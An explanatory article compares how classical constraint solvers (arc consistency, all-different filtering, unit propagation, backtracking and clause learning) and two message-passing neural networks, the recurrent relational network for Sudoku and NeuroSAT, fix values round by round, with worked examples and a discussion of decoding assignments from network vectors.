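# How recurrent relational networks and NeuroSAT fix values round by round, compared with classical constraint solvers

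## How do classical solvers fix values, and in what order?

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and constraints that specify which combinations of values are allowed. Examples include timetabling, circuit verification and Sudoku. Programs for solving such problems date back to the early 1960s. They use deduction to rule out impossible values, and guess when deduction can go no further. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on the same problems. Two such networks, the recurrent relational network (for Sudoku) and NeuroSAT (for logical formulas), pass messages over a graph for many rounds. A provisional answer can be read after each round, showing how the digits or truth values settle.

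A classical solver usually has no single order of deduction to compare with the order in which a neural network settles its values. There are several kinds of deduction, which differ a good deal in strength, and even within one kind the programmer chooses part of the order.

### Sudoku and satisfiability in one form

In *Consistency in Networks of Relations*, Mackworth (1977) described the task as a set of variables, a domain for each, and a set of predicates that the values must satisfy together. A variable's domain here is the set of values still possible for it, so domains shrink as a solver works.

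Sudoku has 81 variables, one for each cell. An empty cell starts with the domain 1 to 9, and a clue starts with a single digit. Simonis (2005), in *Sudoku as a Constraint Problem*, writes the rules as 27 all-different constraints, one for each row, column and 3×3 box. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so one can also write the rules as 810 not-equal constraints between pairs of cells. Both versions have the same solutions, but a solver can deduce much more from the all-different constraints. Simonis calls a puzzle well posed if it has exactly one solution.

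Boolean satisfiability is the same kind of problem with only two values, true and false. A literal is a variable or its negation, written x or ¬x. A clause is a set of literals, at least one of which must be true. For example, (x ∨ ¬y), read "x or not y", rules out only the case where x is false and y is true. A formula is a set of clauses, and the task is to find truth values that make every clause true or show that none exist. Sudoku can be written in this form with 729 variables, one for each statement such as "the top left cell holds a 4".

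### Arc consistency

Plain backtracking, the obvious way to solve a constraint problem, fills in the variables one at a time, checks each constraint as soon as all its variables have values, and on a failure goes back to the latest variable with an untried value. Mackworth objects that it repeats the same failures. In his small example, the values are letters, and the constraints require one letter to come before another in the alphabet. The second variable cannot be *a*, because the third has to precede it, but plain backtracking tries *a* there and fails three times, once for each value of the first variable.

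Mackworth's remedy is to remove such values before the search begins. A problem is arc consistent when, for any two variables that share a constraint, every remaining value of each is compatible with some remaining value of the other. His best-known procedure for reaching this state is AC-3. It first deletes values that break a constraint on a single variable and then proceeds as follows.

1. Put every pair of variables that share a constraint on a list, once in each direction.
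2. Take any pair (k, m) off the list. Delete from the domain of k every value that has no compatible partner in the domain of m.
3. If this deleted anything, put back on the list every pair (i, k) in which i shares a constraint with k, except (m, k).
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

The exception in step 3 saves work because the values that k has just lost had no partner in m, so no value of m depended on them. If any domain becomes empty, the problem has no solution. Mackworth also gives a cruder procedure, AC-1, which repeatedly sweeps over all the pairs until a whole sweep changes nothing. AC-1 repeats unnecessary checks, but its structure is closer to that of a message-passing network, which updates every node in every round.

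For example, three cells A, B and C in one row might have the domains {4}, {4, 7} and {4, 7, 9}. Revising (B, A) deletes 4 from B, because A's only value is 4 and the two cells must differ. This leaves B with 7. Revising (C, A) deletes 4 from C, and revising (C, B) then deletes 7, which leaves C with 9. If the program took (C, B) off the list first, it would delete nothing, because B would still have two values. But the later change to B would put (C, B) back on the list, and C would still end with 9.

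The example also shows how little a not-equal constraint can do. Regin (1994) points out in *A filtering algorithm for constraints of difference* that such a constraint removes a value from one variable only when the other variable has a single value left. If the neighbouring cell still has two or more candidates, at least one of them differs from the digit being checked, so that digit has a partner and stays. Arc consistency on the 810 pairs therefore amounts to what beginners do with a pencil, crossing out the digits of filled cells and filling a cell when one digit remains. Van Hoeve's 2001 survey of ways to handle these constraints, *The alldifferent Constraint*, calls this the standard procedure and notes that it "might seem rather poor or naive" but that many constraint solvers had used it with success.

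### All-different consistency

Beginners also learn to look for hidden singles, which the pairwise rules miss. Suppose that 5 can go into only one cell of a row, and that this cell could still hold 2, 5 or 8. The cell must hold the 5, because a row of nine cells has to contain all nine digits. Arc consistency on the pairs does not find this, since there may be no cell with only one candidate left. As Simonis describes it, the weak form of propagation fills a cell that has one digit left, but does not find hidden singles.

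All-different consistency is the stronger state that catches it. In this state, every remaining value of a cell belongs to some way of filling the whole row, column or box with different digits. No such filling exists with 2 or 8 in the cell, so the solver removes both.

All-different consistency also handles larger patterns. If three cells of a row have the domains {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, none of them is settled and the pairwise rules delete nothing. But the three cells must take 1, 2 and 3 in some order, so the other six cells of the row can lose all three digits. Regin gives an example with six variables, whose domains are these three followed by {2, 4}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {6, 7}. The fourth variable loses 2 and must be 4. The fifth then loses 3 and 4, which leaves {5, 6}, and the sixth is unchanged.

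Both patterns follow from Hall's theorem, which van Hoeve uses throughout his survey. An all-different constraint has a solution unless some group of variables has fewer possible values between them than there are variables in the group. When the two numbers are equal, no variable outside the group can take any of those values. A hidden single is also a case of this, because eight cells share eight digits, which leaves the ninth digit for the ninth cell.

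Regin's algorithm finds the digits that can't go in each cell of a row without checking every group of cells or listing the 362,880 orders in which nine digits can fill the row, both of which would be slow. It builds a graph with the cells on one side and the digits on the other, and draws a line from each cell to every digit in its domain. Each way of filling the row is then a matching, a set of nine lines that touches each cell and each digit once. The algorithm first finds one matching. Any other matching differs from it only by digits changing places around closed loops, so a line that is neither in the first matching nor on such a loop can't be part of any filling, and the algorithm deletes it. If a constraint has more values than variables, the algorithm also keeps lines on chains that begin at an unused value. Once it has a matching, it can find the loops in time proportional to the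 size of the graph.

This settles each row, column and box completely, but only one at a time. A digit can survive all 27 constraints and still belong to no solution, because the fillings that support it in the row clash with those that support it in the column. Treating constraints jointly soon takes a lot of computation. In *Propagating Conjunctions of AllDifferent Constraints*, Bessiere, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010) report that finding a common matching for even two overlapping all-different constraints is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody has a fast method for all cases and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This partly explains why solvers usually handle the constraints separately and pass the deletions between them.

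### How far each strength gets

Simonis measured how much the stronger propagation helps. He took puzzles from newspapers, magazines and online collections and counted how many a program solved by propagation alone, without guessing. The table shows some of his results. "Not-equal only" means arc consistency on the pairwise not-equal constraints. For the next column of the table, Simonis adds a second set of variables, one for each digit in each row, column and box, whose value is the cell where that digit goes. Weak propagation on these variables finds the hidden singles.

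| Puzzles | Number | Not-equal only | With hidden singles | All-different | All-different with shaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Times*, "mild" | 26 | 42.31% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *The Times*, "difficult" | 45 | 17.78% | 93.33% | 97.78% | 100% |
| *The Times*, "fiendish" | 25 | 0% | 36% | 88% | 100% |
| *Daily Telegraph*, "diabolical" | 12 | 0% | 0% | 8.33% | 100% |
| Puzzles with 17 clues | 7,611 | 0% | 48.69% | 70.28% | 100% |
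| A collection of very hard puzzles | 100 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 100% |

The newspaper groups are small, so their exact percentages are not very reliable. The 17-clue collection is larger, with 7,611 puzzles that each have the fewest clues then known for a well-posed puzzle. Arc consistency on the pairs solved none of them, while hidden singles alone solved almost half. Simonis solved more by adding constraints that link a row to a box. A row and a box that cross share three cells, so the other six cells of the row must hold the same digits as the other six cells of the box. With 54 such constraints, all-different consistency solved 85.51% of the puzzles, up from 70.28%.

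Shaving, in the last column, tests one value at a time. The program puts a digit into a cell, propagates, and removes the digit from the cell's domain if a contradiction follows directly. Simonis counts a puzzle solved this way as solved without search. But each test could be considered a guess, even though the program never makes a second guess on top of it. On that stricter reading, the "All-different" column gives the share of puzzles solved by deduction alone.

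The schemes also cannot be ranked in a single order of strength. Shaving combined with the weak not-equal rules solved all twelve "diabolical" puzzles, while all-different consistency alone solved one. The same combination solved only 0.62% of the 17-clue puzzles.

When Simonis let the programs guess as well, a weaker propagation rule reached an answer faster than the strongest one. The version with bound consistency, which tests only the smallest and largest value of each domain, averaged 51 milliseconds on his laptop, compared with 322 milliseconds for all-different consistency. The pairwise version averaged 745 milliseconds, with a worst case of 25 seconds.

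The order in which constraint propagation solves a Sudoku depends on which kind of propagation the solver uses. On a typical 17-clue puzzle, the weakest kind deletes candidate values in a short sequence of steps and then stops with cells still open, while all-different consistency often fills the grid.

### Unit propagation

For formulas the basic deduction is unit propagation. When all literals of a clause but one are false, the last one has to be true. The solver sets it so, looks for further clauses that are now down to one open literal, and repeats this until nothing changes. Consider four clauses:

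(a), (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ ¬c), (c ∨ d)

The first clause has a single literal, so a must be true. That makes ¬a false in the second clause, so b must be true. Then ¬b is false, and the third clause requires c to be false. The only literal left in the fourth clause is d, so d must be true. No other order is possible here, because each step after the first depends on the value fixed in the step before it.

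A Boolean variable has only two possible values, so ruling one out fixes the variable immediately. A Sudoku cell can lose seven of its nine candidates one by one and still be undecided, so its trace can include intermediate steps that a Boolean variable's trace can't.

How much unit propagation can deduce also depends on how the problem is written as clauses. If the clauses for a Sudoku puzzle require only that every cell has at least one digit and that no digit occurs twice in a row, column or box, unit propagation finds only what the pairwise rules find. Adding clauses that require each digit to occur somewhere in each row, column and box lets it find hidden singles too. For example, when eight of the nine places for a 5 in a row have been ruled out, the ninth is the only open literal left in its clause, so unit propagation sets it to true.

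Without the clause (a), each of the three remaining clauses in the example has two open literals, so unit propagation cannot fix any values. The formula has plenty of solutions, but the solver has to guess a value to find one.

### Guessing and undoing

In 1962, Davis, Logemann and Loveland described the scheme that most later satisfiability solvers build on in *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving*. Their program ran on an IBM 704 and used three rules. The first was unit propagation, which they called the one-literal clause rule. The second applies when a variable appears only negated or only unnegated in the remaining clauses, and the program can then set it to the value that satisfies every clause containing it. When neither rule applies, the splitting rule picks a variable p and makes two smaller formulas, one with p false and one with p true. The original formula is unsatisfiable only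 if both of these are.

After splitting on p, the program worked on one of the two resulting formulas and wrote the other to magnetic tape. When it found a contradiction, it read back the last record on the tape and continued from there. An earlier version had eliminated p by merging clauses, which made the clauses longer and more numerous and filled up the fast memory. Another advantage of splitting was that it often produced new one-literal clauses for unit propagation to process.

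The same idea applies to Sudoku or any other constraint problem. Mackworth recommends alternating propagation with case analysis, where each case restricts a variable to a single value or to half of its domain. For the comparison with neural networks, backtracking search means this alternation, in which the solver guesses a value, propagates its consequences, and undoes the guess and everything that followed from it if a contradiction appears.

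In 2023 Cané, Coll and colleagues, in *SAT-IT*, presented a teaching tool that displays every step of such a search. Their demonstration formula has seven clauses:

- C0: x3 ∨ x4 ∨ ¬x1 ∨ x5
- C1: ¬x3 ∨ x4 ∨ x5
- C2: x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ ¬x1
- C3: x1 ∨ x2
- C4: x1 ∨ ¬x2
- C5: ¬x1 ∨ ¬x5
- C6: ¬x3 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x5

The solver guesses the lowest-numbered open variable and tries "true" first. It sets x1 to true, and C5 then forces x5 to be false. It sets x2 to true, which forces no other variable. It sets x3 to true and reaches a contradiction, because C1 requires x4 to be true and C6 requires it to be false. It sets x3 to false, and C0 and C2 contradict each other over x4. The solver goes back to x2, sets it to false, and repeats both failures of x3, although neither depends on x2. It then sets x1 to false, and C3 requires x2 to be true while C4 requires it to be false. No guess remains to undo, so the formula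 is unsatisfiable. The solver reaches five contradictions in total. Backtracking without unit propagation needs 16 attempts on the same formula.

Conflict-driven clause learning, which Cané and colleagues call the clearly predominant algorithm today, removes the repetition. At the first contradiction, the solver identifies which earlier values caused it. It combines C6 with C1, the clause that had made x4 true. Because C1 contains x4 and C6 contains ¬x4, any solution must satisfy a clause made of their remaining literals, (¬x3 ∨ x5), which the solver adds to the formula. This new clause requires x3 to be false whenever x5 is false. Since x5 became false right after the guess on x1, the solver returns to that point, discards the irrelevant guess on x2, and sets x3 to false by unit propagation. The next contradiction yields the one-literal clause (¬x1), and a third, reached with no guess in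 force, ends the run.

### What a solver's trace contains

The trace of a solver is the sequence of its domains, or of its truth values, over the steps of a run. Satisfiability solvers already keep a trace, called the trail, because they need it to undo guesses. In the run above, the trail just before the first contradiction is x1 (guess), ¬x5 (from C5), x2 (guess), x3 (guess), x4 (from C1). Every value that is not a guess comes with the clause that forced it, so anyone can check the step using that clause and the values before it. The 1962 rule for variables that occur with only one sign is a partial exception. It sets a value because the value does no harm, and the opposite value might also have led to a solution. AC-3 as Mackworth wrote it stores no reasons, but it makes each deletion while examining a particular pair of variables, and that pair is the reason.

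Deductions made before any guess are also permanent, because AC-3, Regin's algorithm and unit propagation never restore a value they have removed. Once a solver has guessed, it can undo the guess and whatever came after it, but nothing earlier. In a Sudoku that propagation alone can solve, every digit is final as soon as it appears in the trace.

The end result of propagation does not depend on the order of the steps. Mackworth noted that order affects only the efficiency of a related procedure that works on paths of variables. In *The Rough Guide to Constraint Propagation* (1999), Apt proved that the outcome is independent of order for a family of procedures that includes AC-3. The proof requires that a step never restores a value, and that starting a step from smaller domains never makes it end with larger ones. Call a set of domains stable if no step can delete anything from it, and take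 any stable set within the starting domains. The solver's domains contain this set at the start, and they still contain it after every step, because a step that deletes none of its values from the smaller domains cannot delete them from the larger ones. Since domains are finite and only shrink, every run stops, and it stops at stable domains. Each run's final domains therefore contain those of every other run, so all runs end with the same domains. *Constraint Programming viewed as Rule-based Programming* applies the same lemma to rules of the form "if these variables lie in these sets, then y is not a", and every Sudoku deduction described above can be written in that form.

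The order in which cells reach their digits is only partly fixed. In the three-cell example, B has to reach its digit before C does, whatever the program takes off its list first, because only the 7 in B removes 7 from C. Two cells at opposite ends of the grid that depend on different clues can come in either order, depending on the order of the list. If a cell has two independent reasons for its digit, different runs can fix it for different reasons. A trace from one run of AC-3 therefore contains some orderings that the puzzle requires and others that result only from the order of the list, and only the required ones are worth looking for in a neural network.

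The order of guesses, however, does matter. A formula with many solutions may give a different one for each order, while a well-posed Sudoku always gives the same grid but takes a different amount of computation. Davis and his co-authors already suspected that the choice of p was "quite critical" for the length of the computation, though they ran no tests and took the first entry in their table. A trail therefore marks and numbers its guesses. Each value's decision level is the number of guesses in force when the solver set it, so values at level 0 follow from the formula alone. The 1962 program kept its record of guesses on a reel of tape, which stored the untried alternative to each guess. A contradiction with no record left to read proved that the formula had no solution.

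## How do the two networks compute?

Both networks work on a graph in which each node stands for a cell, a literal or a clause and carries a list of numbers. In every round, all nodes exchange messages with their neighbours and update their numbers. The programmer builds the graph from the constraints, but the networks have to learn from examples that neighbouring cells hold different digits or that a clause needs a true literal.

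### Message passing on a graph

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number, called the loss, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The main building block of both networks is the multilayer perceptron, which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of parameters, adds further parameters, replaces negative results with zero, and repeats these steps a few times.

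A multilayer perceptron accepts only lists of one fixed length, but formulas come in all sizes. A graph neural network gets round this, as Selsam (2019) explains in *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem*. Every node has a vector, or list of numbers, of the same length. One round replaces each vector xᵢ like this:

new xᵢ = N(xᵢ, Σ xⱼ), where the sum runs over all neighbours j of node i

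N is a small neural network, and every node uses the same one in every round, so the number of parameters is the same for any graph size. The sum has the same length whether a node has two neighbours or twenty, and it does not depend on the order of the neighbours.

In a simplified example, three nodes form a chain, A–B–C. Each node has a single number instead of a vector, and each round adds its neighbours' numbers to its own. If A, B and C start at 1, 0 and 0, they become 1, 1 and 0 after the first round, and 2, 2 and 1 after the second. C does not change until the second round because information travels one edge per round. Selsam mentions scaling the number of rounds with the width of the graph, so that information can pass between every pair of nodes.

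All nodes in a message-passing round compute from the same earlier values, whereas AC-3 works through a list whose order the programmer has to choose. Some of the ordering in an AC-3 trace results only from that list, and a network's trace has no equivalent.

### The recurrent relational network

In *Recurrent Relational Networks*, Palm, Paquet and Winther (2017) designed a network for tasks that take many dependent steps and tested it on Sudoku, among other tasks. They extended the relational network of Santoro and colleagues, which has a single round, by repeating that round with the same parameters. They did not expect to replace conventional Sudoku programs, which they call superior in every respect except that they cannot learn jointly with a larger network, such as one that reads the puzzle from an image.

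The graph has 81 nodes, one for each cell, and edges in both directions between any two cells that share a row, column or box. Each cell has 20 neighbours, so the network computes 1,620 messages per round. The edges join the same 810 pairs of cells as the not-equal version of the rules. No node represents a whole row, so the network has to make deductions about a row, such as finding a hidden single, by combining messages between pairs of cells.

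Each node j has an input vector xⱼ. To compute it, the network looks up three lists of 16 learned numbers, one for the digit in the cell (0 if it is empty), one for its row and one for its column, and passes them through a multilayer perceptron. The node also has a hidden state hⱼ, which changes from round to round and starts out equal to xⱼ. Round t consists of four computations:

1. mᵢⱼ(t) = f(hᵢ(t−1), hⱼ(t−1)) is the message from cell i to its neighbour j.
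2. mⱼ(t) = Σ mᵢⱼ(t) adds up the messages from the 20 neighbours i of cell j.
3. hⱼ(t) = g(hⱼ(t−1), xⱼ, mⱼ(t)) is the new hidden state.
4. oⱼ(t) = r(hⱼ(t)) gives a probability for each of the nine digits.

The message function f is a multilayer perceptron. Palm and colleagues explain its purpose with the beginner's rule that a cell holding a 7 should send its neighbours a message ruling out 7 for them. But nobody programs this rule into f, which could learn to send something quite different.

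The message also depends on the state of the receiving cell. Palm and colleagues point out that a cell can therefore in effect ignore a message, depending on its own state and the sender's. The network could learn a schedule in which some cells wait for others, even though all of them update in every round. They say the design allows this but do not test whether the trained network does it.

The node function g passes the input xⱼ and the summed messages through a multilayer perceptron and then through an LSTM. An LSTM is a standard recurrent unit with a separate memory vector, and its parameters control how much of that memory each round overwrites. Because xⱼ enters again in every round, the network does not have to store the clue in its hidden state, and Palm and colleagues found this important for stability. The equations treat a clue cell like any other and do not force its output to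 match the clue. A digit's probability can also rise again after falling almost to zero. The network has to learn any permanence in training, whereas AC-3 and Regin's algorithm never restore a value they have removed.

The output function r computes a score for each digit with one table of parameters. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If one digit has a score of 3 and the other eight have 0, the first gets a probability of about 0.72 and the others about 0.036 each. The whole network has 201,194 parameters.

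Any two cells are at most two edges apart, because the cell where the row of one crosses the column of the other is a neighbour of both. Every clue can therefore influence every cell within two rounds. If a puzzle takes ten or twenty rounds, this is probably because some conclusions depend on earlier ones, as in constraint propagation, since distance accounts for at most two rounds.

When Palm and colleagues set the row and column numbers in the trained network's input to zero, the network solved as many of the hardest puzzles as before. Without those numbers, it has no direct way to distinguish neighbours in a cell's row, column or box, because it adds all 20 messages together. A hidden single depends on just one of these groups, so the network would have to find it indirectly, over several rounds, or solve the puzzle without using it.

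### Training on Sudoku

Palm and colleagues began with 49,151 different 17-clue puzzles that Gordon Royle had collected, and solved them with a conventional program. They set aside 10,000 for testing and 1,000 for validation (checking progress during training), which left 38,151 for training. To make easier puzzles, they drew puzzles at random from each group and added between 0 and 17 digits from the solution. They then relabelled the digits at random, for example turning every 1 into a 5. For each number of added digits, they made 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test puzzles. This gave 216,000 puzzles in all, with 17 to 34 clues each.

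Adding correct digits to a puzzle cannot create a second solution, so each cell still has only one correct digit to compare with the network's output during training.

The network runs for 32 rounds in training. The loss after each round is the sum, over all 81 cells, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. A cell with equal probabilities for all nine digits adds about 2.2 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.99 for the correct digit adds 0.01. Training took 300,000 parameter updates with 256 puzzles each, so it used each of the 180,000 training puzzles more than 400 times on average.

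This loss discourages guessing in the network's output. Suppose the computation so far leaves 4 and 7 equally likely for a cell. If the network gives each digit a probability of 0.5, the cell adds 0.69 to the loss whichever is correct. If it gives one digit 0.99 and the other 0.01, the cell adds either 0.01 or 4.6, for an average of 2.3. Backtracking search picks one value here, but a network with this loss does better to spread its probability until further computation favors one digit.

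Palm and colleagues also worry that a loss at every round might push the network towards a greedy procedure that gets stuck. They reply that the output depends on the hidden state only through the function r, so one part of the state could hold the current best answer for several rounds while another part is used for other computation. If so, the decoded digits would show only part of the computation, and the network could make and drop a guess that never appears in them. They suggest this as a possibility but do not check whether the trained network does it.

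"Recurrent Relational Networks" gives two reasons for applying the loss at every round. First, the correct digits are the same in each round, so training favours a procedure that reaches the answer and then stays there. Second, with a loss only at the end, the correction has to pass back through all the rounds and tends to shrink on the way, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

Palm and colleagues also tried a version with a loss only at the last round. It was harder to train, performed worse and did not learn a procedure whose answers settle as the rounds continue. They give no figures for this version.

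### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) applied message passing to formulas. Its network, NeuroSAT, predicts only whether a formula is satisfiable.

A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a graph with 2n literal nodes and m clause nodes. One kind of edge joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and another joins each literal to its negation. Every node has a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same learned vector, Linit, and all clauses start with another, Cinit. A round has two stages:

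1. Each clause c updates: new c = Cupdate(c, Σ Lmsg(ℓ)), where the sum runs over the literals ℓ in c.
2. Each literal ℓ updates: new ℓ = Lupdate(ℓ, Σ Cmsg(c), ¬ℓ), where the sum runs over the clauses c that contain ℓ.

Here c, ℓ and ¬ℓ stand for the vectors of those nodes. Lmsg and Cmsg are multilayer perceptrons that compute the messages, and Cupdate and Lupdate are LSTMs, whose extra memory starts at zero. With the clause vectors as the rows of a table C and the literal vectors as the rows of a table L, the two stages become:

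C(t+1) = Cupdate(C(t), G · Lmsg(L(t)))

L(t+1) = Lupdate(L(t), Gᵀ · Cmsg(C(t+1)), Flip(L(t)))

G is a table with a 1 wherever a clause contains a literal and a 0 elsewhere, and Gᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged. The flip operator swaps each literal's row with that of its negation, so x1 receives the vector of ¬x1. Each literal's update uses the clause vectors from the same round, so information can pass from a literal to the others in its clause within one round.

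After the last round, a multilayer perceptron called Lvote turns each literal's vector into a single number, the literal vote. The network predicts "satisfiable" if the mean of the 2n votes is positive and "unsatisfiable" if it is negative, with more confidence the further the mean is from zero. A high vote for x1 counts towards "satisfiable" but does not mean that x1 is true, so Selsam and colleagues had to find another way to read truth values from the literal vectors.

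NeuroSAT's input does not number the variables or mark which literal in each pair is negated, so renaming variables, or swapping x1 and ¬x1 throughout the formula, does not change the computation. Unlike the teaching solver of Cané and colleagues, NeuroSAT cannot favour low-numbered variables or the value "true". Any preference for fixing some variables before others must come from the structure of the formula.

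NeuroSAT's design also keeps it from learning some facts about formulas, several of which Selsam lists. If a formula splits into two parts with no variables in common, no message can pass between them. One unsatisfiable part makes the whole formula unsatisfiable, but NeuroSAT averages the votes, so the other part's votes can outweigh those of the unsatisfiable part. Taking the smallest vote instead would avoid this, but Selsam found that version harder to train. Repeating a clause also changes the sums in NeuroSAT's messages, even though it doesn't change the formula's meaning and would not affect unit propagation.

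### One round on a small formula

Selsam and colleagues illustrate the design with a formula of two clauses, (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ x2). If x2 is true, both clauses hold whatever the value of x1. If x2 is false, the first clause requires x1 to be true and the second requires it to be false, so every solution has x2 true.

At the start, all four literals have the vector Linit. Each clause contains two literals, so both receive the message 2a, where a = Lmsg(Linit). Since they also started from the same vector, their new vectors are identical. Write b for the message that Cmsg computes from this new clause vector. In the second stage, the literals receive the following:

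| Literal | Clauses that contain it | Sum of clause messages | Vector from its negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | first | b | Linit |
| ¬x1 | second | b | Linit |
| x2 | both | 2b | Linit |
| ¬x2 | none | 0 | Linit |

After one round, the vectors of x2 and ¬x2 can differ from each other and from those of x1 and ¬x1, but only because the literals occur in different numbers of clauses. In any formula, the first round depends only on such counts. A clause's vector reflects how many literals the clause has, and a literal's vector reflects the lengths of the clauses that contain the literal. The vector of x2 can't depend on ¬x2 occurring in no clause until the second round, when the flip operator passes it the new vector of ¬x2.

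Unit propagation cannot set any variable in this formula, because both clauses have two open literals. The 1962 rule for variables that occur with only one sign sets x2 to true immediately. NeuroSAT has the information to apply the same rule by the end of the second round, but it may not learn to do so.

The vectors of x1 and ¬x1 remain identical however long the network runs. Swapping these two literals only swaps the clauses, so both literals receive the same messages in every round. This does no harm here, because either value of x1 gives a solution. But in the formula (x1 ∨ x2), (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), all four literals are in equivalent positions, so their vectors also stay identical. The formula has two solutions, one with only x1 true and one with only x2 true, and the vectors favour neither. A backtracking solver would guess a value. Random formulas of the size that NeuroSAT trains on are rarely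 so symmetrical. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) start every node from random numbers instead, which breaks such ties.

### The formulas for training NeuroSAT

A network can often predict satisfiability from crude statistics. If satisfiable formulas tended to have fewer clauses, for example, counting clauses would go a long way. Selsam and colleagues therefore wrote a generator, SR(n), that produces formulas with n variables in pairs, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable. It works as follows:

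1. Choose a clause length k at random, with an average a little over 4.
2. Pick k different variables at random, negate each with probability one half, and add the resulting clause to the formula.
3. Ask a conventional solver, MiniSat, whether the formula is still satisfiable. If it is, go back to step 1.
4. If it is not, keep this formula as the unsatisfiable one. Negate a single literal in the last clause to obtain the satisfiable one.

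Step 4 always works. Before the generator added the last clause, the formula had at least one solution. Each of its solutions must make every literal in the last clause false, since otherwise the formula would have stayed satisfiable. Negating any one of these literals therefore makes the clause true in all those solutions. The two formulas differ only in the sign of one literal in the last clause, so they have the same number of clauses and the same variables in each clause.

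By the same argument, each variable in the last clause has the same value in every solution of the satisfiable formula. These variables are fixed, like the cells of a Sudoku, but others may be free, so the formula may have many solutions.

Unit propagation, however, cannot find even the determined values at the start. The generator computes the clause length as 1, plus another 1 with probability 0.7, plus a random number that is at least 1 and averages 2.5. About 12 percent of clauses have exactly two literals and none has fewer, so a solver that relies on unit propagation has to guess before it can deduce anything. Selsam and colleagues report that, for a formula with 40 variables, MiniSat needs over a hundred unit propagations on average and has to undo several guesses at once almost ten times. To check the difficulty another way, they trained an LSTM on a plain encoding of the clauses,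 without the graph, and it did no better than chance even on its training examples.

NeuroSAT trained on millions of such formulas with 10 to 40 variables, running 26 rounds on each. A formula with 40 variables has around 200 clauses and about a thousand literal occurrences. The loss compares the mean vote after round 26 with a single bit that records whether the formula is satisfiable.

### The correct digit at every round, or one bit at the end

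Palm and colleagues tried applying the loss only at the last round, and the experiment failed. NeuroSAT's loss also applies only at the last round, but Selsam and colleagues report that when the network finds a solution, its literal votes converge and it stops changing. A network can therefore settle without a loss at every round. The two networks differ in task, graph and training data, and neither paper explains why the Sudoku network needed the extra losses.

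Sudoku also makes it easy to supply a correct value for every variable, because each puzzle has only one solution. A formula can have several, and a loss on individual variables would penalise a network for finding a valid solution other than the one in the training data. Mojžíšek and colleagues trained simplified versions of NeuroSAT to predict assignments. They used a conventional solver to find the solution closest to the network's current answer, and took that as the target.

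Other extensions of NeuroSAT also learn assignments directly. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) describes training NeuroSAT's architecture either on assignments from a solver or on a loss that needs no solution. Mojžíšek and colleagues give a formula for such a loss, which uses the network's probabilities to compute how likely each clause is to hold. For example, if x and y each have a 0.5 probability of being true, the clause (x ∨ ¬y) scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) reports that NLocalSAT, another extension, outputs a probability for each variable at every round. Its traces are therefore easier to read than NeuroSAT's.

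Selsam and colleagues also trained their architecture to predict, for each literal, whether some solution makes it true. They mention briefly that this version made reasonable predictions within a few rounds, whereas the original NeuroSAT typically switches abruptly from "unsatisfiable" to "satisfiable" when it finds a solution. Both versions use the same architecture, so the abrupt switch comes at least partly from the training target.

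The Sudoku network's loss falls when the network gives a correct digit a higher probability in an earlier round, so training directly rewards fixing cells early. NeuroSAT's training data contain no assignments. A run that comes within one variable of a solution by round 10 has the same loss as one that makes no progress until round 25, if both end with the same mean vote.

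## How is a fixed value recognised, and how can two orders be compared?

A solver's trail lists values in the order the solver set them, but a network keeps no such list. After each round, it has a vector for every node. To compare its order with a solver's, a researcher must first turn these vectors into digits or truth values and decide when a value counts as fixed.

### Reading an assignment from the vectors

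In the Sudoku network, a cell's decoded digit is the one with the highest probability in that round. Palm and colleagues scored the network only on the last round's probabilities, but trained it to predict the correct digits in every round. Since each cell is read separately, the grid decoded from an early round can have two 5s in the same row.

NeuroSAT has no output for single variables, but their values can sometimes be read from the literal votes. Selsam and colleagues plot these votes for a formula with 20 variables. After the votes converge, most variables have one literal with a distinctly higher vote than its negation, and in that run the higher votes mark a satisfying assignment. They don't do so reliably in general, because the votes show the assignment only when the function Lvote happens to preserve a difference already present in the literal vectors.

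Selsam and colleagues therefore decode the vectors directly. Once NeuroSAT has found a solution, the vectors form two clusters, one of true literals and one of false literals. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run k-means, a standard clustering method, on the 2n literal vectors to find two cluster centres, Δ₁ and Δ₂.
2. Put variable i in the first group if ‖xᵢ − Δ₁‖² + ‖¬xᵢ − Δ₂‖² < ‖xᵢ − Δ₂‖² + ‖¬xᵢ − Δ₁‖², and in the second group otherwise.
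3. Try two assignments, one with the first group true and the second false, and one the other way round.

Here xᵢ and ¬xᵢ are the vectors of the two literals, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance. The left side is small if xᵢ lies near the first centre and ¬xᵢ near the second. Multiplying out the squares reduces the condition to (xᵢ − ¬xᵢ) · (Δ₁ − Δ₂) > 0, which holds when xᵢ lies further than ¬xᵢ in the direction from Δ₂ to Δ₁. The procedure can therefore never make a literal and its negation both true. Step 3 is necessary because k-means does not determine which cluster holds the true literals. On satisfiable test formulas with 40 variables, the procedure found a solution for 70 percent, while NeuroSAT correctly predicted "satisfiable" for 73 percent.

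A trace needs an assignment for every round, which causes two difficulties. First, k-means can swap the labels of the two centres from one round to the next, making every variable appear to flip. The researcher has to match the labels across rounds, for example by working backwards from the final one. Second, k-means finds two clusters in any set of vectors, even when the clusters are unrelated to truth values. In a run that Selsam and colleagues plot in two dimensions, no straight line separates the literals that end up true from those that end up false until the network finds its solution.

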